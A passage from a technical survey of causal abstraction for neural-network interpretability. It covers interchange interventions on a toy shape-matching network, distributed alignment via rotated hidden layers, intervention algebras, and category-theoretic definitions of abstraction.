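(The journal version labels the output neuron for F "True", which would reverse every answer. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a notebook that accompanies it, has the labels the right way round. The notebook also adds a tiny constant to the other output neuron, to break the tie when F is 0.)

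The alignment assigns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to Y1 and the other four to Y2. It assigns two input neurons to each shape and the output neurons to Z, and it discards the second hidden layer.

Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The table shows the effect of replacing the activations of either group of hidden neurons, or both, with their values on the source input.

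| Groups taken from the source | p | q | F | Network's answer | Y1 and Y2 in the algorithm | Algorithm's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.617 | 1.617ε | False | True, False | False |
| Y2's group | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True, True | True |
| Y1's group | 1.581 | 1.617 | about −3.16 | True | False, False | True |
| Both | 1.581 | 0 | 1.581ε | False | False, True | False |

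A complete check tests every combination of base and source inputs. With three shapes in four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. An intervention on one of the two groups needs a base and a source, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. An intervention on both groups can use a different source for each, which gives 81³ = 531,441. The code in Geiger's notebook instead tests a random sample of 2,048 interventions on a version with 20 objects, and the network gives the right answer every time.

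For the three shapes, one can prove the result without running anything. Under all of these interventions, p and q are each 0 or one of the three distances between different shapes (1.304, 1.581 and 1.617). The three cases above therefore cover every intervention, and the network agrees with the algorithm for any ε between 0 and about 0.89.

### Where the values of hidden neurons come from

An alignment also needs a value map for each group, which translates the group's activations into values of the high-level variable. The researcher can write this map down directly for the inputs and outputs, but nobody knows in advance what an activation of four hidden neurons means. Geiger and colleagues therefore derive the maps for hidden groups by running the network and the algorithm on every input. For each input, they map the group's activation to the value that the high-level variable takes. The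 map is undefined for activations that no input produces.

In the shapes network, this gives Y1's group a map with only seven entries. All three matching pairs produce the activation (0, 0, 0, 0), which maps to True. The six ordered pairs of different shapes produce six distinct activations, such as (0, 0, 0.670, 0.634) for a pentagon followed by a triangle, and these map to False.

The evidence for the algorithm comes from the network's outputs, especially after interventions on the hidden groups. Without interventions on the hidden neurons, the values of Y1 and Y2 are not evidence, because these maps automatically make them right on every input.

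The construction fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different high-level values. Suppose the alignment assigned only the first two hidden neurons to Y1. A pentagon followed by a triangle would give them the activation (0, 0), and so would two pentagons. But Y1 is False for the first pair and True for the second, so (0, 0) would have to map to both. The interventions would not match either, because setting the two neurons to (0, 0) has the same effect on the network whichever pair is the source, while the algorithm gives different answers for the two pairs.

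Comparing outputs doesn't always reveal such a conflict. Suppose Y1 and Y2 also recorded which shape a matching pair contains, but Z still depended only on whether each pair matches. The algorithm's outputs would stay the same under every interchange intervention, so they would still agree with the network's. But the activation (0, 0, 0, 0) would now have to map to "two pentagons", "two squares" and "two triangles" at once, so the algorithm would not be a constructive abstraction. In general, if the outputs agree under all interchange interventions, a conflict can only involve high-level values that have the same effect on the algorithm's output.

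In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) list agreement on outputs separately from the requirement that activations determine high-level values. They assume that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet this requirement because different inputs lead to different activations. But if every input has its own activation, a value map exists for any property of the input, including properties that the network never uses. The map's existence is then no evidence that the network uses a property, and that evidence has to come from interventions.

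In a trained network, the right groups are also unknown. Geiger trains a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on about a million examples of the same task, using random objects instead of three fixed shapes. The network is correct at least 99% of the time on objects that were not in its training data. This accuracy doesn't show whether the network compares each pair first, as the algorithm does. Geiger and colleagues write that looking at the weights of such a network doesn't help either.

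### What changed from the original definitions

The versions for networks have no contexts, and so no distribution over them. The inputs play the role of contexts, and every allowed intervention has to fix every input. This keeps the strictness of Beckers and Halpern's approach, so the two drug models, which agreed only because of the mix of patients, would not pass. But the definition also ignores how common an input is, so a single mismatch refutes an abstraction even if nobody will ever use that input. The empty intervention ∅ is no longer allowed. In the shapes network, it would leave all the input neurons at their default value of 0, which doesn't represent any shape.

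The alignment also fixes ω, which Rubenstein and colleagues left open. This difference matters when testing a claim about a network, although Geiger and colleagues consider it inessential. If a researcher proposes that four particular neurons compare the first pair of shapes, the alignment fixes in advance which high-level intervention corresponds to each activation of those neurons. One mismatch then refutes the proposal, whereas a free choice of ω would let the researcher look for a better counterpart after each failure. Because this ω covers only interventions on whole groups, switching off one of the four neurons, or any neuron in the second hidden layer, is not evidence for or against the algorithm.

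*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that isn't in Beckers and Halpern's definitions. The network and the algorithm must share the same inputs, and the network's most probable answer must match the algorithm's answer on every input, even without an intervention on hidden neurons. Relabelling a wrong algorithm's answers therefore can't make it count as an abstraction of the network.

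Value maps may also be partial, whereas Beckers and Halpern require them to be total, so that every possible activation has a high-level value. The shapes network would fail this requirement. Let ε be 0.1, and set Y1's group to (0.01, 0, 0, 0), an activation that no input produces. The network then outputs False both when the second pair matches, where F is 0.001, and when it is a triangle and a square, where F is about 0.14. But in the algorithm, changing Y2 changes the answer whatever the value of Y1, so neither True nor False is a correct value for this activation. A smaller ε doesn't solve the problem, because the same thing then happens at smaller activations.

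When an algorithm has several steps, a partial map can leave a later variable without a value. This happens if an intervention on the group for one step gives the group for a later step an activation that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues' definition counts this as a failure even if the final output is right, but a test that compares only outputs would miss it. The problem can't arise in the shapes example, since neither Y1 nor Y2 depends on the other.

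The partial maps also restrict interventions to activations that some input produces, so an abstraction doesn't constrain what the network does with other activations. For example, a researcher who doubles an activation to strengthen its effect can't rely on the algorithm to predict the result. Beckers and Halpern's version would cover this case, because it requires agreement on every intervention that τ can translate. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their 2026 paper and use the "input-restricted" version.

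Some recent definitions cover even less. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, so it requires agreement only on those pairs. *PLOT* (2026) doesn't treat success on the tested pairs as proof of a constructive abstraction. Such tests specify which part of the network to change, but they don't provide a map from its activations to high-level values.

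## What if a concept is spread across many neurons?

Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons, but networks often don't store information that way. Geiger and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons, which help represent several concepts, are common in both artificial and biological networks. If two concepts share the same neurons, no grouping can separate them.

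### Two concepts in two neurons

Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that computes AND. Its inputs X1 and X2 are 0 or 1, and it has two hidden neurons:

- N1 = 0.940·X1 + 0.342·X2
- N2 = −0.342·X1 + 0.940·X2
- Z = 1 if 1.282·N1 + 0.598·N2 = 2, and 0 otherwise

The numbers 0.940 and 0.342 are the rounded cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer contains the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The weighted sum in the last equation equals X1 + X2, so Z is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm has A = X1, B = X2 and Z = A AND B.

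| X1, X2 | N1 | N2 | A | B | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.940 | −0.342 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.342 | 0.940 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.282 | 0.598 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we assign N1 to A and N2 to B, we can read A off N1 and B off N2, because each neuron has a different value on each of the four inputs. But the interventions don't match. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 0), setting A to its source value of 1 changes the algorithm's answer to 1. Setting N1 to its source value of 0.940 brings the network's weighted sum to only 1.77, so its answer stays 0. The reverse assignment fails on the same pair of inputs.

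Setting N1 to about 1.12 would force the network to output 1, but the two neurons would then encode A = 0.73 and B = 1.27. This changes both concepts and gives neither a sensible value. Setting both neurons fixes both concepts, and no hard intervention sets A to 1 while leaving B alone.

A soft intervention comes closer. The equations

- N1 = 0.940 + 0.342·X2
- N2 = −0.342 + 0.940·X2

set A to 1 and let B follow X2 as before. The problem appears when someone has already set B to 0 by a similar soft intervention. The new equations discard the earlier ones and bring X2 back, so B is no longer 0. Hard and soft interventions replace a neuron's whole equation, and here that equation also contains the other concept.

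### Changing an equation without discarding it

Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals. An interventional is a function that takes the old equations of some variables and returns new ones. To set A to 1 in the AND network, take the values n1 and n2 that the current equations for N1 and N2 would return, and compute b = 0.342·n1 + 0.940·n2, which is the current value of B. The new equations then return

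- N1 = 0.940 + 0.342·b
- N2 = −0.342 + 0.940·b

If an earlier operation has set B to 0, then b is 0 and the neurons become 0.940 and −0.342. In the table, these values correspond to A = 1 and B = 0, so B keeps the value that the earlier operation gave it.

Soft interventions are the special case in which the new equations don't depend on the old ones, and hard interventions are soft interventions whose new equations are constants.

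As they stand, interventionals are far too general, because any change to a model's equations counts as one. In a model where X is always 0 and Y is true if X > 5, one interventional negates Y's equation, so that Y is true if X ≤ 5. A soft intervention could make the same change, and repeating that soft intervention would have no further effect. But repeating the interventional restores the original equation, so the second operation doesn't override the first.

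Another interventional negates Y's equation and makes X equal to 6 when Y is true and 0 otherwise. Applying it once produces the contradictory two-state model from the discussion of feedback loops, and applying it twice produces the version with two solutions. Neither operation sets a variable to a fixed value.

### Two laws

To single out the well-behaved interventionals, Geiger and colleagues start from two laws that hard interventions obey:

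- Operations on different targets commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.
- If two operations have the same target, the later one wins, as if the earlier one had never happened.

An intervention algebra is a set of operations that combine in exactly the same way as the hard interventions on some set of variables. These don't have to be the model's own variables.

Their Theorem 20 states that any collection of basic operations, sorted by target, yields an intervention algebra under the two laws. The algebra consists of all finite sequences of these operations, with two sequences treated as equal only if the two laws make them so.

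The proof reduces each sequence to a normal form in two steps. The first step deletes every operation that a later one with the same target overrides, so "set Y to 1, set X to 2, set Y to 3" becomes "set X to 2, set Y to 3". The second step sorts the remaining operations by target, in an order chosen in advance. Both steps use only the two laws, so every sequence is equal to its normal form. Applying either law to a sequence leaves its normal form unchanged. Two sequences are therefore equal exactly when they have the same normal form.

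A normal form contains at most one operation for each target, just as a hard intervention assigns at most one value to each variable. We can therefore treat each target as a variable and the operations on it as that variable's possible values.

Theorem 21 applies the same argument to soft interventions. Soft interventions on single variables obey both laws, so they and their combinations form an intervention algebra. Each new variable records which equation the corresponding old variable has. The problem in the AND network is that the targets in this algebra are neurons, not concepts.

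The two laws are not quite enough for operations on an actual model, because combinations of operations can be equal in ways the laws don't require. For example, "set the last digit of a number to 0" and "set the last two digits to 0" commute, and repeating either one changes nothing, so both laws hold if we treat the operations as having different targets. But doing both is the same as only setting the last two digits to 0, which can't happen with hard interventions on two different variables. So one also has to check that different normal forms are different operations. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* points out that parametric interventions, in which the new equation can depend on the old one, don't always form an intervention algebra.

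### Setting one digit of a number

Operations on single digits do form one. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the variables are integers, and each interventional fixes one decimal digit of one variable. If the old equation returns x, and d is the digit of x in place p (counting from 0 on the right), the new equation returns

x − d·10ᵖ + q·10ᵖ,

which puts the digit q in that place. For example, suppose the equation returns 472. Setting the tens digit to 0 gives 402, and then setting the hundreds digit to 9 gives 902. The other order gives 972 and then 902. Setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 0 has the same effect as just setting it to 0.

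Suppose a single neuron stores a two-digit number whose tens and units digits represent two different concepts. No grouping of neurons can separate the concepts, but an interventional can set one digit and leave the other unchanged. Such operations behave like hard interventions on a model with a separate variable for each digit.

### Rewriting a model in new variables

The definition of exact transformation can now include these operations. Each model has an intervention algebra of interventionals. For every interventional I on which ω is defined, τ must map the solutions of L under I onto the solutions of H under ω(I). Both maps may be partial but must be surjective, and ω must preserve order. The order now comes from the algebra, with I ≤ J if carrying out I after J changes nothing. For hard interventions, this is the original order.

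A bijective translation is an exact transformation that loses no detail. Let F be the function that takes a state of the model and computes every equation once from it. Let τ be an invertible map from the model's states to the states of a new set of variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, write the equations of the translated model compactly as

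F* = τ ∘ F ∘ τ⁻¹.

In other words, one translates the new variables back into the old ones, computes the old equations once, and translates the result forward.

For the AND network, let τ leave X1, X2 and Z as they are and undo the rotation of the hidden layer:

- A = 0.940·N1 − 0.342·N2
- B = 0.342·N1 + 0.940·N2

Substituting the old equations for N1 and N2 into the first line gives

A = (0.940² + 0.342²)·X1 + (0.940·0.342 − 0.342·0.940)·X2 = X1,

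because the squares of the sine and the cosine add up to 1. In the same way, B = X2. To find the equation for Z, we write N1 and N2 in terms of A and B, and the weighted sum becomes A + B. So Z is 1 if A + B = 2, and 0 otherwise.

The two concepts are now separate variables, and the AND algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. The abstraction's value maps are partial, since A and B can be any real numbers in the network but only 0 or 1 in the algorithm. The test that failed before now succeeds. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), we set A to 1 and keep B at 1. Translating this back changes the neuron values from (0.342, 0.940) to (1.282, 0.598), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

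This kind of test, called a distributed interchange intervention, translates the hidden layer into new variables, sets some of them to the values they take on a source input, and translates back. It comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe its use on a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. Researchers found no grouping of the network's neurons that made the tree-shaped algorithm a constructive abstraction, but the algorithm became one after they rotated a hidden layer.

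### Why a translation is always exact

Every hard intervention on the translated model overwrites some of the new variables with constants. Call this overwriting step O. The corresponding interventional on the original model replaces F with

τ⁻¹ ∘ O ∘ τ ∘ F.

It evaluates the old equations, translates the result, overwrites the chosen variables and translates back. When τ is the rotation, this is the operation that set A to 1 earlier.

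A state v is a solution of the altered original model if v = τ⁻¹(O(τ(F(v)))). Applying τ to both sides gives

τ(v) = O(τ(F(v))) = O(F*(τ(v))),

which is the condition for τ(v) to be a solution of the translated model after the hard intervention. Since τ is invertible, the argument also works in reverse. The two sets of solutions therefore correspond exactly, even if there are several solutions or none.

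The interventionals also form an intervention algebra. If we apply one with overwriting step O and then another with O′, the τ⁻¹ from the first cancels the τ from the second. The result is τ⁻¹ ∘ O′ ∘ O ∘ τ ∘ F, so the interventionals combine just as the hard interventions do.

### Which translations make a difference?

A translation can also stop an abstraction from being constructive. Zaghw and colleagues take two binary variables, X1 and X2, which the high-level model simply copies. They replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 if they are equal, and keep X2 as Y2. The intervention do(X1 = 0) then becomes "copy Y2 into Y1", which is not a hard intervention. Recovering X1 also requires both Y1 and Y2, so the high-level variables no longer correspond to separate groups of low-level variables. The abstraction is therefore no longer constructive, although the translation is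 still exact.

Their main theorem is that a translation preserves every constructive abstraction with a given set of groups if and only if it recodes the values within each group separately and then optionally rearranges the variables, with the groups moving along with them. Other translations may still preserve some of these abstractions. For example, suppose a high-level model of four binary variables records only whether X1 and X2 differ and whether X3 and X4 differ. Flipping both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1 mixes the two groups, but it preserves this abstraction because it doesn't change whether either pair differs.

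The inverse of a recoding within groups is also a recoding within groups. So if a proposed grouping fails, rotating the neurons inside each group can't make it work. The translation has to mix neurons from different groups, as in the AND network.

A rotation isn't always enough either. According to the linear representation hypothesis, linear maps suffice to find the concepts in a network. Geiger and colleagues consider this too restrictive to build into a definition, and count any set of variables as modular features if a bijective translation gives access to them and they form an intervention algebra. They mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, storing each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol and whose order of magnitude encodes its position. Separating the two requires a non-linear map, as does splitting a number into its digits.

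### The formal account by Lorenz and Tull

A natural definition of distributed abstraction is translation followed by constructive abstraction, but the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* doesn't state this definition separately. Lorenz and Tull point out that earlier work introduced distributed interchange interventions without deriving their form or defining the corresponding kind of abstraction. The formula that Geiger and colleagues print for these interventions replaces each variable's equation with a constant, the value that variable takes once the altered network has run. This gives the right state for one base input, but the network would no longer respond if the input changed.

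Lorenz and Tull instead derive the interventions on L from hard interventions on an intermediate model M, using an invertible map τ from L's variables to M's. They call the resulting interventions distributed do-interventions. These have the form τ⁻¹ ∘ O ∘ τ ∘ F, so the altered equations still depend on the input. If H is a constructive abstraction of M, they call the whole relation between L and H an iso-constructive abstraction. If the models only have to agree on interchange interventions, it is an iso-interchange abstraction. Both definitions belong to a broader framework based on category theory.

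Lorenz and Tull also require the invertible map to translate inputs separately from all other variables and to produce an acyclic model. The interventions on M must likewise correspond to acyclic versions of L. Geiger and colleagues require neither condition on the map for bijective translations in general. For distributed interchange interventions, they require inputs to stay exactly as they are, whereas Lorenz and Tull allow inputs to be recoded.

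The second restriction matters when a map mixes variables from different layers. Take a network with Y = X and Z = Y, and translate it into the sum P = Y + Z and the difference Q = Y − Z. The formula for F* gives

- P = X + ½·(P + Q)
- Q = X − ½·(P + Q)

Each variable is now its own parent. The equations still have the right solution (for X = 3, P is 6 and Q is 0), so this is a valid bijective translation. However, Lorenz and Tull exclude it. Sutter and colleagues avoid such loops in their 2025 definition of distributed abstraction by using a separate invertible map for each layer.

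The restrictions let Lorenz and Tull treat each model as a process that takes inputs and returns a single result. Iso-constructive abstractions are the class mentioned earlier that is strong in their sense even when high-level variables share low-level ones. In the example with the sum and difference of two variables, setting the sum while leaving the difference alone is a distributed do-intervention.

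### How much freedom should the map have?

Geiger, Harding and Icard call the combination of the two steps abstraction-under-translation. They define it relative to a class of permitted maps, which might be only rotations, all linear maps or all invertible maps.

They illustrate the choice with a model that solves hierarchical equality using two variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches. But that pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so an invertible map can replace D2 with a variable that records it. The translated model is the familiar tree-shaped algorithm.

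Setting "the first pair matches" to true in the translated model requires two changes in the original. D1 becomes true, and D2 now computes whether the second pair matches. (The paper gives these changes for setting the variable to false, but in that case D1 would have to be false and D2 would have to compute whether the second pair differs.)

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the original model implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation provides full control over each of the algorithm's variables. But they doubt that the algorithm would be a good explanation, because it might not help predict how the system handles new kinds of objects. The freedom to choose the translation has more serious consequences for neural networks. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if all invertible maps are permitted, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves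 a task implements every algorithm for it. Their 2026 paper shows that even linear maps can produce spurious matches.

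## What do category theory and measure theory add?

Each definition so far has its own notation for the two-route condition and its own proofs of similar facts, such as that an abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction. Category theory, which studies how maps combine, expresses most of these conditions as a single equation. Measure theory, the general theory behind probability, provides a way to define causal models that have no equations and can have infinitely many variables.

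### Channels between finite sets

A category consists of objects and morphisms, where each morphism goes from one object to another. A morphism f from A to B and a morphism g from B to C combine into a morphism g ∘ f from A to C, read as "f, then g". When one combines several morphisms, the grouping makes no difference. Every object has an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is combined with unchanged.

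In the category that Rischel and Weichwald call FinStoch, the objects are finite sets and the morphisms are channels. A channel from X to Y gives a probability distribution over Y for each x in X. It is a stochastic matrix, with one row for each x and entries in each row that add up to 1. Combining channels means multiplying matrices:

(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x).

A function is a channel with a single 1 in each row. In Xia and Bareinboim's cholesterol model, the channel from HDL and LDL to heart disease is

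| HDL, LDL | No disease | Disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

### A causal model as a functor

A causal graph without any numbers also gives a category. Each variable becomes a wire, and its mechanism becomes a box with the variable's parents as inputs and the variable as output. The objects are lists of variables. The morphisms are all the diagrams one can build by connecting boxes and copying or discarding wires.

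A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). The functors in this section also preserve copying and discarding. Englberger and Dhami, like Lorenz and Tull, define a causal model as a functor from the diagrams of a graph to a category such as FinStoch. The functor maps each variable to its set of values and each box to a channel P(X | parents of X). These choices determine the channel for every larger diagram. A structural equation is a box whose channel is a function, with the exogenous variable as an extra input.

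An intervention on X deletes the box for X and leaves its wire open as an input. The new diagram gives a channel that takes any value x and returns the distribution after do(X = x). In the cholesterol model, the diet feeds the boxes for HDL and LDL, which feed the box for heart disease. Deleting the boxes for HDL and LDL leaves the matrix above.

### The two routes as one equation

Suppose F and G are functors from the same category. A natural transformation from F to G consists of a morphism τ_A from F(A) to G(A) for every object A, such that

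τ_B ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ τ_A for every morphism f from A to B.

If F gives the low-level channels and G the high-level ones, this is the two-route condition. The left side runs the low-level model and then simplifies the output, while the right side simplifies the input and then runs the high-level model. When the two models have different graphs, another functor first translates high-level diagrams into low-level ones.

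For total cholesterol, τ adds HDL and LDL and leaves heart disease unchanged. The equation requires a matrix with three rows, one for each total, that reproduces the four rows above. The rows for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to equal the row for a total of 1, but they differ, so no such matrix exists.

The equation has the advantage that it carries over to combinations. If it holds for f from A to B and for g from B to C, then

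τ_C ∘ F(g) ∘ F(f) = G(g) ∘ τ_B ∘ F(f) = G(g) ∘ G(f) ∘ τ_A,

so it also holds for g ∘ f. Checking the individual boxes is therefore enough to establish it for every diagram built from them.

### Errors that add up

Rischel and Weichwald instead use a category whose objects are causal models and whose morphisms are transformations between them. A transformation contains a function from low-level to high-level values and the intervention kernel described earlier, which gives a low-level way of carrying out each high-level intervention. Intervening in the low-level model and then mapping the result to high-level values need not exactly match intervening in the high-level model directly, so each transformation has an error.

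The error is the largest distance between two distributions, over all sets of high-level variables and all settings of those variables. For each setting, the high-level model predicts one distribution. The other comes from using the kernel to choose a low-level intervention, running the low-level model and translating the result.

They measure distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Imagine that a fair coin decides which of two distributions to draw from. The divergence is the amount of information that the outcome provides about the coin, and the distance is its square root. For transformations f from L to M and g from M to H, they prove that

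error(g ∘ f) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

The proof uses the triangle inequality and the fact that passing two distributions through the same channel never increases the distance between them. One can therefore replace H's prediction with M's, then M's with L's, and add the two distances.

Not every measure of error behaves this well. In their example, two air conditioners have settings from 1 to 100, chosen independently and uniformly, and the temperature T also ranges from 1 to 100. The probability that T = n is proportional to

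- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100;
- 1/n³ if only the first one is;
- 1/100ⁿ otherwise.

A simplified model M′ removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and M″ also removes that of the first. If someone sets both air conditioners to 100, the predictions for T differ.

| Comparison | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M and M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
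| M′ and M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| M and M″ | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence for the two steps together is more than twice the sum of the divergences for the separate steps. The probability that T is above 1 is 39% under M but only about 1% under M″. (The paper gives 0.01%, which doesn't fit its formulas.) Rischel and Weichwald show that the total can be arbitrarily large even if both steps have arbitrarily small divergences, so a modeller who simplifies in stages can't rely on small errors at each stage to keep the total error small. This is a problem for Weichwald's approximate version of exact transformation, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

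The bound also helps when the detailed model M is imperfect. Suppose experiments show that M is within some distance of reality. Then we know without new experiments that M′ is within that distance plus the error of the transformation, as long as people measure the variables of M′ and carry out its interventions as the transformation specifies.

In earlier work by Beckers and colleagues, the modeller chooses a distance between high-level outcomes and uses it to measure error. Rischel and Weichwald object that the modeller would have to decide how much each difference matters before knowing whether the high-level variables are any good. But their own distance does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If the true temperature is certain to be 20, a confident prediction of 21 has the same error as a confident prediction of 90. Rischel and Weichwald note that distances between outcomes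 also give a bound of this kind if no map in the model increases the distance between two points.

### Translating one mechanism at a time

Two other accounts treat abstraction as a natural transformation between models. Otsuka and Saigo's 2022 account requires the map between graphs to preserve causal links. Lorenz and Tull consider it better suited to equivalent models than to real simplifications.

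Englberger and Dhami start from a functor that translates each high-level diagram into a low-level one. If a diagram uses each box at most once, its translation must too. H is then an abstraction of L if there is a natural transformation, whose components are functions rather than random channels, from L's channels for the translated diagrams to H's channels. The definition also covers continuous variables because it allows categories other than FinStoch. They state that, for probabilistic models, this definition is equivalent to agreement about all interventions on whole groups, but this theorem needs a correction.

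They also propose an "effect-focused" version, in which the natural transformation runs from H to L. For each high-level value, a channel ε fills in the low-level details at random, and the condition becomes

ε_B ∘ H(f) = L(f) ∘ ε_A.

Category theory and measure theory show that ε must use the low-level model's conditional probabilities for the details, given the high-level value. The original version can merge only values that have the same effects, whereas this version merges values that respond in the same way to their causes.

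Total cholesterol passes this test, although it fails the original one. At a total of 1, half of the people have high HDL and half have high LDL, whichever diet they follow. The total therefore preserves everything about how the diet affects HDL and LDL. Filling in the details at random gives the average risk of 50%, so a high-level model with this risk satisfies the equation. This high-level model correctly predicts the effect of the diet in the model, but not the effect of a new diet that raises only LDL.

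Englberger and Dhami apply the same idea to voters and advertisements. A group's total votes in favour are an adequate summary if the advertisements provide no further information about who voted in favour once we know the total. The members needn't be equally likely to vote in favour. Suppose an advertisement raises one person's probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and another's from 1/5 to 1/3, and they vote independently. If exactly one of them votes in favour, the probability that it is the first person is 80%, with or without the advertisement.

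### Questions that go down and interventions that go up

Lorenz and Tull build their account around queries, which are the questions a model has to answer. The answer to an abstract query, such as "What happens if someone sets S?", is a channel that takes any value of S as input. Feeding 1 into that channel answers the concrete query "What happens under do(S = 1)?"

An abstraction needs functions τ from low-level to high-level values, which must be surjective for finite sets. It also has to match queries, in one of two directions:

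- A downward abstraction assigns a low-level query π(Q) to each high-level query Q, such that τ ∘ π(Q) = Q ∘ τ.
- An upward abstraction assigns a high-level query ω(Q) to some of the low-level queries Q, such that τ ∘ Q = ω(Q) ∘ τ. Every high-level query must be ω(Q) for at least one Q.

In the example with two causes and their sum, the downward map sends the abstract query "set S" to "set X1 and X2". Both models receive the same pair of values, and the high-level model first adds them. Feeding in particular values gives an upward map, in which do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) both become do(S = 1). A downward map between concrete interventions could not capture this, because it would have to send do(S = 1) to only one of the two. Lorenz and Tull prove that a downward abstraction always gives an upward one in this way.

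Most earlier definitions come from a suitable choice of queries.

| Definition | Direction | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact transformation | Upward | Any chosen interventions |
| Constructive abstraction | Downward | Setting whole groups of variables |
| Abstraction tested by interchange interventions | Downward | Setting groups to the values they have on other inputs |
| Counterfactual consistency for whole groups | Downward | Several interventions in the same context |
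| Xia and Bareinboim's Q-τ consistency | Upward | Chosen counterfactual probabilities |
| Distributed abstraction | Upward | Interventions on the variables of a translated model |

Earlier research on causal abstraction used only upward maps. Lorenz and Tull argue that downward maps are more fundamental, because a downward abstraction is simply a functor with a natural transformation, and because most of the specific definitions have this form. The argument is convincing for constructive abstraction, which depends on how variables are grouped rather than on their particular values. But abstract queries cover every value of a variable. In the room with two light bulbs, a person could remove a bulb but not switch it on. Expressing this restriction requires concrete queries, and therefore an upward map.

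Lorenz and Tull suggest replacing order preservation with the stronger condition that ω should preserve the result of carrying out one intervention after another. This would rule out the earlier example in which do(X2 = 0) becomes do(Y1 = 1) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) becomes do(Y1 = 0). Setting X2 to 0 after setting both variables to 0 changes nothing at the low level, but the corresponding high-level interventions, do(Y1 = 0) followed by do(Y1 = 1), change Y1 from 0 to 1.

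The same equations make sense for models that aren't probabilistic in the ordinary sense, and Lorenz and Tull extend their definitions to quantum circuits, which might have classical causal models as abstractions.

### Mechanism-level abstraction

Constructive abstraction compares whole models under interventions. Lorenz and Tull define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which also compares the models' parts. Each high-level mechanism must correspond to a low-level diagram that has the same effect after applying τ. Replacing every high-level box with its low-level diagram must also give the correct low-level diagram for each intervention.

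Mechanism-level abstraction is easier to check than constructive abstraction. In the voting example, the high-level model has six variables that aren't inputs: two advertisements, three group totals and the winner. Constructive abstraction requires agreement for each of the 2⁶ = 64 subsets of these variables that an intervention could set. For mechanism-level abstraction, six equations are enough, one for each mechanism. Agreement under interventions then follows, because an intervention only deletes boxes.

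Whether a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level depends only on the graphs and the grouping. For a high-level variable X, let N(X) contain every low-level variable from which a directed path leads to X's group without passing through the groups of X's parents. It includes X's own group. These are the variables that help to compute X's group once the groups of its parents are fixed. Lorenz and Tull call a grouping

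- simple if N(X) never contains a variable from another high-level variable's group;
- extra-simple if N(X) and N(Y) never overlap for different X and Y.

They prove that a constructive abstraction between deterministic models is mechanism-level exactly when its grouping is simple. For probabilistic models, the grouping must be extra-simple. (A third version of the theorem, which also keeps track of discarded wires, adds a further condition.)

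The gas grill model without Gas level meets both conditions. Gas level belongs only to N(Flame), and the diagram for the high-level flame contains the boxes for Gas level and Flame.

Omitting a variable with two effects is less straightforward. Suppose smoking causes tar deposits, tar causes cancer and shortness of breath, and the high-level model leaves out tar. Tar then belongs to both N(Cancer) and N(Shortness of breath), so the grouping is simple but not extra-simple. The low-level diagram uses the box for tar once and copies the result, while replacing the two high-level mechanisms separately uses the box twice. If smoking determines whether there is tar, the two uses agree and the abstraction works. But suppose only half of smokers have tar deposits, and tar always causes both effects. Then half of smokers have both effects if the box is used once, but only a quarter do if it is used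 twice independently.

In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, the low-level model sets Y = X·Z, but the high-level Y doesn't depend on Z. The grouping isn't simple because the low-level Y depends on Z, which belongs to another high-level variable's group. The abstraction is therefore constructive but not mechanism-level. Adding an arrow from Z to Y in the high-level graph would make the grouping simple, even though Z would still have no effect on Y.

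Englberger and Dhami's definition, once corrected, is also mechanism-level abstraction. They claim that for any two sets of variables, only one diagram from one to the other uses each box at most once. Lorenz and Tull refute this with the graph X → Y. One such diagram feeds the given value of X into the box for Y. Another discards the given value, uses the box for X to produce a new one, and feeds that into the box for Y. Only the first represents an intervention on X.

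If one keeps only the diagrams that represent interventions, their definition becomes mechanism-level abstraction with an especially simple grouping. It therefore doesn't include every constructive abstraction, as their theorem implies. For example, it excludes the deterministic version of the tar example. Lorenz and Tull leave open how much this matters in practice, since Beckers and Halpern's main examples of constructive abstraction are mechanism-level.

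### Causal spaces

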